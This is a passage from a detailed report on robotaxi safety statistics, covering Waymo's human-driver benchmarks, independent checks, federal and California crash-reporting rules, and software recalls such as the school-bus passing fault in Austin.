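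### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo starts with police records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates. It removes freeways from both, because its cars have driven few freeway miles. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes instead of the crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing crashes per mile for human drivers with crashed vehicles per mile for Waymo would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

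Adjusting the human crash rate for where the driving happens is more complicated. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6. If a robotaxi fleet does 80 percent of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is with 3.4, the rate human drivers would have if they split their miles the same way. Waymo reweights the human figures like this across small areas of each city.

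People also fail to report many crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never learn of 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the reported injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not apply the correction to crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which people probably report more reliably.

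Waymo's traffic data are annual averages, so its comparison with human drivers does not account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. In 2026 the company introduced benchmarks that break down human crashes by time as well as place, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

Empty robotaxis also lower Waymo's injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. But this can't account for most of the improvement. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82 percent.

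The most common objection to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver is that the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard "way too low". Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average rate, a figure that is invented but generous to them, Waymo's reduction would still be about 90 percent for serious injuries and 64 percent for all injuries. The average is the right comparison for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but not for deciding how well a machine ought to drive.

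### Checks from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, carried out and paid for the most independent study, the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when companies had to report even trivial contacts. The researchers therefore read 736 crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it.

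Only 22 percent of the crashes qualified, even with every "maybe" counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (interval 60 to 75 percent). The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The method is subjective, but it avoids Waymo's assumption about how many crashes people fail to report, and the reduction is still large.

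The study is much less informative about the crashes that matter most for perception. It includes only one collision between a Waymo car and a pedestrian, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 169 percent of the human rate. For cyclists, three collisions gave a rate slightly above the human one, with an even wider range of uncertainty. Waymo's newer data show larger and statistically clearer reductions for pedestrians and cyclists, but these depend on Waymo's own benchmark.

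The results varied by city. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there, too few to support a conclusion. In San Francisco, its crash rate was 35 percent lower than the human rate, about half the reduction in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Because that figure is based on only 25 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 58 percent. The human rate for San Francisco may also be too low. Injury crashes make up 53 percent of police-reported crashes around San Francisco but 29 percent in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco go unreported. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76 percent lower than the human rate.

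San Francisco also shows how much Waymo's adjustment for place matters. The next table compares Waymo's benchmarks with the human injury rates from the IIHS study, divided by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes. All figures are crashed vehicles per million miles.

| City | IIHS human rate | After the correction for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
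| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two sets of figures are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is 3.6 times the IIHS one. Some of the gap is justified, because IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland and quieter suburbs, while Waymo weights its figure toward the dense streets where its cars drive most. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. If Waymo used the regional rate for San Francisco, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 percent to about 71 percent. If it also dropped the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 57 percent, so the dispute is about how large the reduction is.

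Insurance claims provide another check because they do not depend on police reports. Waymo cites two studies that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo staff. In the larger one, which covers 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the newer safety equipment in Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

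None of these studies is fully independent of Waymo. All use its mileage figures, and IIHS also relied on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. Two of the IIHS researchers had earlier worked with Waymo staff on guidelines for such comparisons. The agreement between different methods is still good evidence, because police records, crash descriptions and insurance claims are unlikely to all be wrong by so much in the same direction. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded only that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

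### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to measure their rate. If a car causes events at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no events in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

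*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles. That paper objects that such estimates use a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes upper bounds designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

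Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the RAND distance, but at least two people died in crashes involving its driverless cars over those miles. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him. The Waymo did not run into the person who died in either crash.

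Both crashes still belong in the comparison, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong. With two events, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The IIHS data provide a better comparison than the national average, which includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths instead of crashed vehicles. In the IIHS data, 4,895 drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city driving, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

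At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The actual count of two is encouraging, but there would be a 6 percent chance of seeing two or fewer if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths. The evidence on serious injuries is far stronger, because the expected number is about ten times as large.

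A few new crashes could change these figures. In July 2026, after the period Waymo's data cover, a woman was critically injured in a crash in Los Angeles. Waymo said another car hit her as she pushed a cart across the street, then swerved into oncoming traffic and hit a Waymo vehicle, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). If the police classify her injuries as serious, this will be Waymo's first serious-injury crash in Los Angeles, although Waymo may not have been at fault.

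### Pooling old miles with new ones

Waymo reaches 271.3 million miles only by combining every version of its software and several cities. Researchers often pool data this way when they study car safety equipment. Waymo's recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown so fast, with about 51 million of the total coming from April to June 2026. But passengers ride with the current version, which may be better or worse than the average of its predecessors.

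Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and uses one software version for six weeks. Over those 24 million miles, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 16, so Waymo would be able to see a sharp rise in injury crashes. But even if nobody died, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Waymo therefore can't use road data to show that any single version has a low enough rate of fatal crashes.

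New cities raise the same difficulty. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and would have had none about 15 percent of the time. Waymo (2025) explained that it initially left Atlanta out of its comparisons and combined total because it had driven too few miles there. Leaving out new cities is statistically sensible, but the headline figure then describes the cities where the cars have had the most practice.

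Raw counts can mislead in the opposite direction. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while the rate per mile fell.

### Tesla, Zoox and Cruise

Waymo's record is poor evidence about any other company. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, argued in 2023 that driverless cars in California had been crashing more often per mile than human drivers. Her early data included many very slight contacts, which the IIHS researchers later excluded, but her claim still looks right about Cruise. IIHS counted 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars that a reasonable person would or might have reported. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles before Cruise stopped driverless service, so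 it had nearly eight such crashes per million miles, about six times Waymo's rate and twice the human rate in the same study.

Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine crashes in Austin in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. Every car had a safety monitor aboard. He compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one every 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported crashes. Unlike Waymo, he does not adjust for place or road type.

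A comparison with Waymo avoids some of these problems. By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles, while Waymo had averaged one crash every 98,000, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. With only 14 crashes, Tesla's true figure could be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. Waymo's figure falls just inside that range, so the gap could be due to chance. But NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, when Tesla's service was starting. Much of Waymo's total comes from the years when companies had to report almost any contact, so the comparison probably makes Tesla look better than it should.

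Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in which a remote operator was driving, one into a metal fence and the other into a construction barricade. Because these were not software failures, they should count when measuring the service's safety but not the car's perception.

Tesla said on its July earnings call that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if the claim is true, it proves very little, because by the rule of three, a clean record over that distance is compatible with a serious crash every 127,000 miles. Human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles, according to Waymo's benchmark.

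There is also too little data to estimate the Cybercab's crash rate. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers its first two months in service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened during driverless robotaxi trips at no more than about 5 miles an hour, and that the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver. We can't tell whether eight crashes is a good or terrible result without knowing how many miles the Cybercabs drove.

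IIHS researchers judged that 10 of Zoox's crashes through 2024 might have warranted a police report, but they could not calculate a rate because Zoox did not publish its mileage.

### Misreadings that hit nothing

A car can misread the road often and still have a low crash rate, because most mistakes happen when nobody is in the way. Suppose a fleet misreads a road closure once every 100,000 miles, and one misreading in 500 injures someone. These errors would cause one injury crash every 50 million miles, or 0.02 per million miles. Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 per million miles, so this would add about 3 percent, too little to notice. Yet a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would misread 40 closures a week, and the people at risk would mostly be road workers.

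The rate of Waymo's closed-lane incidents is unknown. There were 11 in the autumn, but calculating a rate requires the number of freeway miles its cars drove in those weeks. The rate would be one incident every 91,000 miles if they drove a million miles, or one every 909,000 if they drove ten million. Incidents per closure passed would be a better measure, because a mile of open freeway does not test whether a car recognises cones. There is also no human benchmark, since nobody systematically counts how often people drive into closed lanes without hitting anything.

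Waymo's main comparison excludes freeways, so it would miss most of this even if a crash followed. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. Police records of human drivers' crashes leave out untouched vehicles too, so the exclusion is statistically fair, but it can hide harm that a robotaxi helps to cause.

Understanding AI describes an example from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto U.S. Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below, and two passengers complained of back pain. The comparison excludes this crash because nothing hit the Waymo car, although the car's presence probably led to the crash.

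So the third premise fails for two large groups of perception errors, those on freeways and those that cause no contact. The crash record can show that Waymo's errors on city streets have seldom hurt people, but not that the errors are rare or that they will stay harmless when the fleet is larger and drives on faster roads. This is one reason Koopman treats a good average as necessary but not sufficient.

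### The cost of waiting

The strongest argument against demanding more evidence is that people die in ordinary traffic in the meantime. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They found that the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

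Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, made a similar point in response to the IIHS study. In a statement reproduced in CDOT's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he said that the public expects driverless cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting" the human record. After its cars had driven about 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that they were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days.

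That estimate assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving, but nearly half of Waymo's California miles are driven without a passenger. If two robotaxi miles replaced each mile in a private car, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 64 percent. Waymo says that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel its safety benefit. This understates its case, because at its current injury rate more than five robotaxi miles would have to replace each human-driven mile. The benefit disappears for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, since those trips put an extra car on the road.

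RAND's argument also assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers. For deaths, this is very hard to establish in advance because of the rule of three, and Cruise's record shows why assuming it is dangerous. A regulator could reasonably let Waymo expand in cities where it has driven tens of millions of miles with a good safety record, while requiring much more caution from a company that publishes no mileage.

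The safety benefit lost during a pause also depends on how much of the service is paused. Shutting down all of Waymo's service would forgo one prevented serious crash every week or so. A freeway ban would forgo far less. If freeways made up 5 percent of a fleet's 4 million weekly miles, and the cars were as much safer than human drivers there as on city streets, the ban would forgo one prevented serious-injury crash about every 25 weeks. That estimate is generous to Waymo, because nobody has yet shown that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, and some of the banned trips would continue on surface streets. A single car entering an occupied work zone at speed could injure several people, so even by the operators' own reasoning, it is easy to justify keeping the cars off freeways for a few months while Waymo corrects the fault.

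## Incident reports, and what they leave out

Waymo's crash record omits most perception errors that don't lead to a collision, and other public records include only some of them. Whether outsiders learn of a perception failure depends on who noticed it, whether the car touched anything, and which state it was driving in.

### How a failure comes to light

A robotaxi records more sensor data than staff can watch, so an operator needs software to pick out moments for review. Useful triggers include hard braking, a sharp swerve, a jolt that suggests contact and a request for remote assistance. These triggers work well for finding false detections, because a car that brakes for a shadow also records the braking. They are much worse at finding missed closures, because the car is less likely to set off a trigger when its perception system misses something completely. If the system treats a coned-off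 lane as open, the car may drive along it smoothly, request no help and record an ordinary trip.

Remote-assistance logs have the same weakness. A car requests help only when its software detects a problem, so the logs leave out errors the software made with high confidence. Waymo told CNN (2026) that it has 70 remote assistants working at any time, half of them in the Philippines.

Passengers, police and bystanders with phones reveal some of the incidents that the reports leave out. A passenger publicised one closed-lane drive in May 2026 when he told CBS News about a police chase. Waymo then disclosed in its June recall filing that several other cars had also driven in closed lanes.

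In November, Waymo listed 11 closed-lane incidents in its recall filing. Earlier coverage had described two episodes, the three cars near Burlingame and the car that tried to pass a traffic break. Between seven and ten of the 11 incidents were apparently new to the public, depending on whether Waymo counted the Burlingame cars separately and whether it included the traffic break. The California DMV knew of at least some of the incidents before the filing, because they had led it to bar the cars from freeways.

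### The federal order

The main federal reporting duty depends on physical contact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as an impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Companies must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. This includes crashes in which the system switched off just before impact.

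A collision can require a report even if the robotaxi touched nothing, as long as its driving contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the collision. That would plausibly cover the 2025 crash in which a pickup fell from U.S. Route 101 after a Waymo car stopped in its lane. Waymo's own safety comparison excludes that crash.

| Report | When a robotaxi company must file it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
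| Five-day | Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment; a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; an airbag deploys; or a vehicle needs towing | Five calendar days after the company has notice |
| Monthly | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | The 15th of the following month |
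| Update | The company receives materially new information about a crash in a five-day report | The 15th of the following month |

"Notice" includes news coverage, complaints and lawsuits, even if the company has not verified them, so a bystander's online video can start the reporting deadline. But the order does not require companies to update monthly reports. If a car clips a pole and the company learns six weeks later that its software misjudged the pole, it does not have to add that to the record.

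The amended order took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. NHTSA still cited this version in its 2026 paperwork. The original 2021 order had a 24-hour reporting requirement, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The law firm Sidley concludes in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the 2025 amendment significantly eased some duties but kept the basic structure. The longer deadline helps anyone studying causes, because engineers have more time to examine the logs before the company files.

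A company that fails to report fully or truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise settled with NHTSA for $1.5 million, far below that maximum.

### What companies may redact

Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields on the federal form: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the narrative. To withhold part of the narrative from the public, a company must bracket the specific words and justify the request, which NHTSA can refuse.

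These are the fields most useful for studying perception. The software version can help show whether a failure happened before or after a fix. The operating-domain field indicates whether the company expected the car to handle that road and weather. The narrative is the natural place to explain what the car detected.

NHTSA warns that its public database may count a crash twice if the agency cannot match two reports of it. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies labelled driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the database alone.

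### California's reports

Until 2026, California's crash reports had a large gap. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found no DMV report from Waymo on the January 2025 pileup that killed a man and his dog, though Waymo had reported hitting a raccoon and running over a vacuum cleaner. Waymo explained that the state's crash reporting covered only testing, while most of its driving was commercial service. The federal database included some of the incidents missing from the state's files, such as the death of KitKat, a well-known shop cat.

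California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to send the department the full federal report on every reportable crash in the state, by the federal deadlines. If NHTSA rescinds its crash-reporting order, California will keep applying the June 2025 requirements.

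The DMV can also demand evidence that the federal form does not include. After a collision, it may require camera footage overlaid with the software's tracking of other road users, and the car's braking and steering commands. This evidence could show whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected them but failed to brake. Companies must record at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision and keep it for three years. The department receives these records, but they are not automatically public.

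Companies with deployment permits must also report their mileage and each "immobilization" of a driverless car every quarter. The definition depends on whether someone intervenes manually, which includes driving the car away, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). A car that blocks a street for several minutes and then leaves by itself may not count as an immobilization.

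Since July 1, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently breaking a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can then ask for details, including every other incident of the same type. This is probably its best tool for finding repeated perception failures, since one notice about a closed lane could lead it to ten similar incidents.

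California has also stopped requiring annual reports of disengagements, the occasions when a test driver took over or the system switched off. The DMV decided that these "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because drivers often take over as a precaution. A test driver's takeover now has to be reported only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This excludes many uninformative takeovers, but a working detector that fails to recognise a row of cones has not obviously malfunctioned, so a takeover that keeps a car out of a closed lane might go unreported.

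The CPUC's data cover the passenger service, including rides, empty miles and stops for remote assistance, but the total number of stops does not show how many followed a perception failure.

### Four events under these rules

Suppose each of these events happens to a Waymo car carrying a passenger in California.

| Event | Federal report | California DMV | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
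| A collision sends a pedestrian to hospital | Within five days | The same report, in full | A narrative; sensor data if the DMV demands them |
| The car enters coned-off lanes and touches nothing | None | Only after a police notice or a DMV request | The alleged violation, unless the DMV asks for more |
| The car brakes hard for a shadow and nobody hits it | None | No routine report | None |
| The car blocks an ambulance without contact | None | A quarterly entry if someone has to intervene; possibly a police notice | Time and place, but not necessarily what the car detected |

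Small differences can determine what gets reported. If the car in the closed lane damages a single cone, the company must report a crash, because its car was the only vehicle involved. If the car narrowly misses the cone at the same speed, nothing enters the federal database, although the road workers were in much the same danger.

If another driver rear-ends the braking car, that may count as a crash, and so may a collision between two other vehicles trying to avoid the car. But whiplash from the braking alone does not count, since there was no impact.

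The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, lists hard-braking events among its new safety metrics, but for deployed cars the rules require that data only with a company's original permit application, covering the previous 12 months. An established operator such as Waymo does not have to file regular braking reports for its passenger service.

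In the ambulance case, a police officer must observe the violation to issue a notice, so a paramedic's complaint is not enough. The DMV can still act on a credible report from a city agency or the public if it receives one.

### Why a narrative seldom identifies perception

Even when a company reports a collision, the report often omits the cause. The company may have to file before its engineers have finished replaying the logs. It also has reason to word the report carefully, since an injured person's lawyer may read it. The Frisc found that Waymo avoided "crash", "hit" and "collide" as verbs in its California reports. Waymo wrote instead that cars and objects "made contact", which makes it harder to tell who ran into whom.

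A narrative can also describe every movement accurately and still omit important facts. Waymo's federal report on the May 2026 collision in Austin did not mention a police officer, but its recall filing on what was probably the same crash did. Because both cars needed towing, Waymo had to report the crash within five days and update the report with any material new information. If Waymo learned of the officer's role after its first report, that was surely material.

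Readers can identify a perception failure from an incident narrative only if it states when the car first detected the other road user, what it classified them as and where it predicted they would go. A few sentences about speed and direction don't provide that information, which the NTSB did publish for Uber's crash in Tempe.

### What cities write down

City agencies keep their own records because their staff have to deal with the cars. After the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo emphasised how many traffic signals without power its cars had crossed. But the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes.

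Both sets of figures may be right, but only the city's show how the failures affected other people. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and at least once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Since July, California has required companies to certify that they will answer such calls within 30 seconds.

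Journalists have used similar records to look for patterns. Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026) reports that Fast Company obtained data on stalled robotaxis from San Francisco's Traffic Management Center, and it presents the stalled cars as a drain on public resources. TechCrunch obtained recordings of emergency calls. Thevergetoday's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (2026) describes one in which a Waymo employee, who wanted officers to drive the car away, explained that the highway patrol had turned all the traffic around but "our car is not able to turn around". The recording gives more detail about what the car could not do than a bare entry for an immobilized vehicle would.

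CNN's investigation was broader, drawing on calls for service, police reports and city council meetings. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) also lists lawsuits among CNN's sources. CNN found hundreds of incidents, including cars on the wrong side of the road in Austin and on light-rail tracks in Phoenix. It described them as only a snapshot, because state and federal rules do not require Waymo to fully track near misses.

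Waymo told CNN that it safely completes more than half a million rides a week. A list of failures doesn't give a failure rate unless it is compared with the number of rides. Assuming, for illustration, that CNN's total was 500 incidents over a year of service at that level, there would be one incident per 52,000 rides. If only one incident in a hundred left a public record, the true rate would be one per 520 rides, and nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer.

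Austin's police have made the complaint most relevant to perception. Lieutenant William White told federal regulators that Waymo's cars often fail to recognise or respond to officers' hand signals, contrary to what the company had told first responders, according to askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. An officer can report whether he signalled and whether the car obeyed, but he cannot tell whether the software missed the signal or detected it and responded wrongly. Austin needs Waymo's logs to distinguish the two.

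### Who should get the data

Robotaxi companies have resisted giving cities more data, citing trade secrets and riders' privacy, according to The Frisc's *Cruise Robotaxis Were Banned From SF Streets*. The privacy concern is real because a precise pickup point and time can reveal where someone lives or which clinic they visit, and a robotaxi's cameras also record people who never agreed to a ride. Detailed detection data could help a competitor, or someone trying to fool the cars. Companies can also reasonably worry that people will compare raw counts without adjusting for fleet size.

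Cities reply that the failures happen on their streets and take up their emergency crews' time. A fire department that knows where cars freeze can plan around those places, but a quarterly state total doesn't show where they are. Cooperation has sometimes been poor. After a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin, city officials called a public safety meeting that the company declined to attend, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

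The cities have the better argument for disclosure of most of the information they need. A record that a car failed to recognise cones and entered a closed lane at a given time reveals no source code or passenger's name. NHTSA has already rejected confidentiality for most of its crash form because police reports and crash databases make similar information widely available. The case for secrecy is stronger for raw video and full sensor logs, which a regulator or court can examine without publishing. Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist who says she was badly hurt when a Waymo passenger opened a door into her path, had to sue to seek such records. Her lawyer told The Frisc that he was still negotiating over which of them were trade secrets.

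## Software recalls, and whether the fix works

In a software recall, a company formally reports to NHTSA that a vehicle or its equipment has a safety defect, with a software update as the remedy. The company has to describe both the defect and the remedy, so recall filings contain some of the most detailed public accounts of robotaxi faults. Waymo owns all the cars that run its system, so it installs the update itself and has no customers to notify.

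### Recalls, updates and restrictions

Companies also routinely update their software without declaring a defect, and such an update can later become a recall remedy. Waymo sent out its school-bus fix in November 2025 and filed the recall a month later.

A recall does not take cars off the road. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the school-bus recall "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road", but the cars kept driving. To keep cars away from a hazard, an operator has to separately restrict where or when they drive. The table shows how the order of these steps varied across four Waymo recalls.

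| Fault | Driving restricted | Recall filed | Software fix on every car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | No | December 10, 2025 | November 17, 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | By April 20, 2026 | May 6, 2026 | Still in development when Waymo filed |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | May 19, 2026 | June 17, 2026 | June 29, 2026 |
| Moving off after an officer's stop signal | None reported | November 19, 2026 | November 6, 2026 |

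In the school-bus and hand-signal cases, the cars already had the new software, so the recalls did not change them. The recalls did put the faults on the public record and give NHTSA stated remedies to check.

The share of cars repaired is a fair measure of progress in a recall of faulty airbags. Waymo took 12 days to update its whole fleet with new software for responding to school buses, but reaching 100 percent did not show whether the software worked. Waymo says it favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

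### Who decides at Waymo

Waymo has engineers on call at all hours who can restrict all or part of the fleet. The Field Safety Committee, with members from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams, reviews problems that come up on the road and can order a fix. The Safety Board, a group of senior executives, decides whether to file a recall.

In October 2025, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of its cars passing stopped school buses and found a software fault. On October 30, Waymo's Field Safety Committee ordered a "hotfix", an update outside the normal release schedule, which the company installed between November 5 and 17. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, after reviewing evidence that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

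Waymo reported "successful validation" before the rollout but did not describe it in the filing. An obvious check would be to replay the recorded incidents with the new software and see whether the car stays stopped. That would test the known cases, but not a bus with unusual lights or a street with a different layout.

During the staged rollout, Waymo could also check how the new software handled real buses. Favarò and colleagues write that the company may measure the success rate per encounter for important traffic rules. The success rate per encounter with a stopped school bus would be the best evidence of whether this fix worked, but Waymo does not appear to have published it.

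### Why the cars moved off

Texas law requires drivers who approach a stopped school bus with its signals on to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm, a hinged sign on the driver's side, was still out. In NHTSA recall 25E084, Waymo traced this behavior to a change in how its software predicted other road users' intentions.

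Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. For example, a car blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out should usually move. By Waymo's account, this feature caused no trouble with school buses until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed the prediction method. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The fix prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

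So the error began in prediction and led the planning software to select an illegal move. Waymo evidently did not find the problem when it tested the new version, before it reached much of the fleet in mid-September.

The first event that Waymo linked to the fault happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and drove on. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped, and drove around the front of a school bus while students were getting off nearby. It is unclear whether these were the same event.

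On October 17, NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 in response to a news report about the Atlanta car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Evidence from Texas soon supported this.

### What Austin's cameras recorded

The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to check video from the cameras it had put on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Its bus drivers had not reported any trouble with Waymo's cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the video showed 19 violations by mid-November. The district put the average at 1.5 a week. In one case, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's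 public schools recorded six more violations.

Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among them. Some of those may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause. FOX 7 Austin reports that the violations began in the first week of classes in August, about a month before Waymo's first known event. Most of the fleet did not yet have the faulty software then, so it is unlikely to have caused the earliest violations.

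Five of the 19 violations happened after November 5, when Waymo told the district that it had updated the software to resolve the problem. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last violation to November 14, three days before Waymo finished the rollout, so some or all of those five cars may have been running the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature, but these violations are poor evidence that the fix failed.

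On November 20, the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said that Waymo "disagreed", according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo said it would not suspend service and believed its updated cars already handled school buses better than human drivers.

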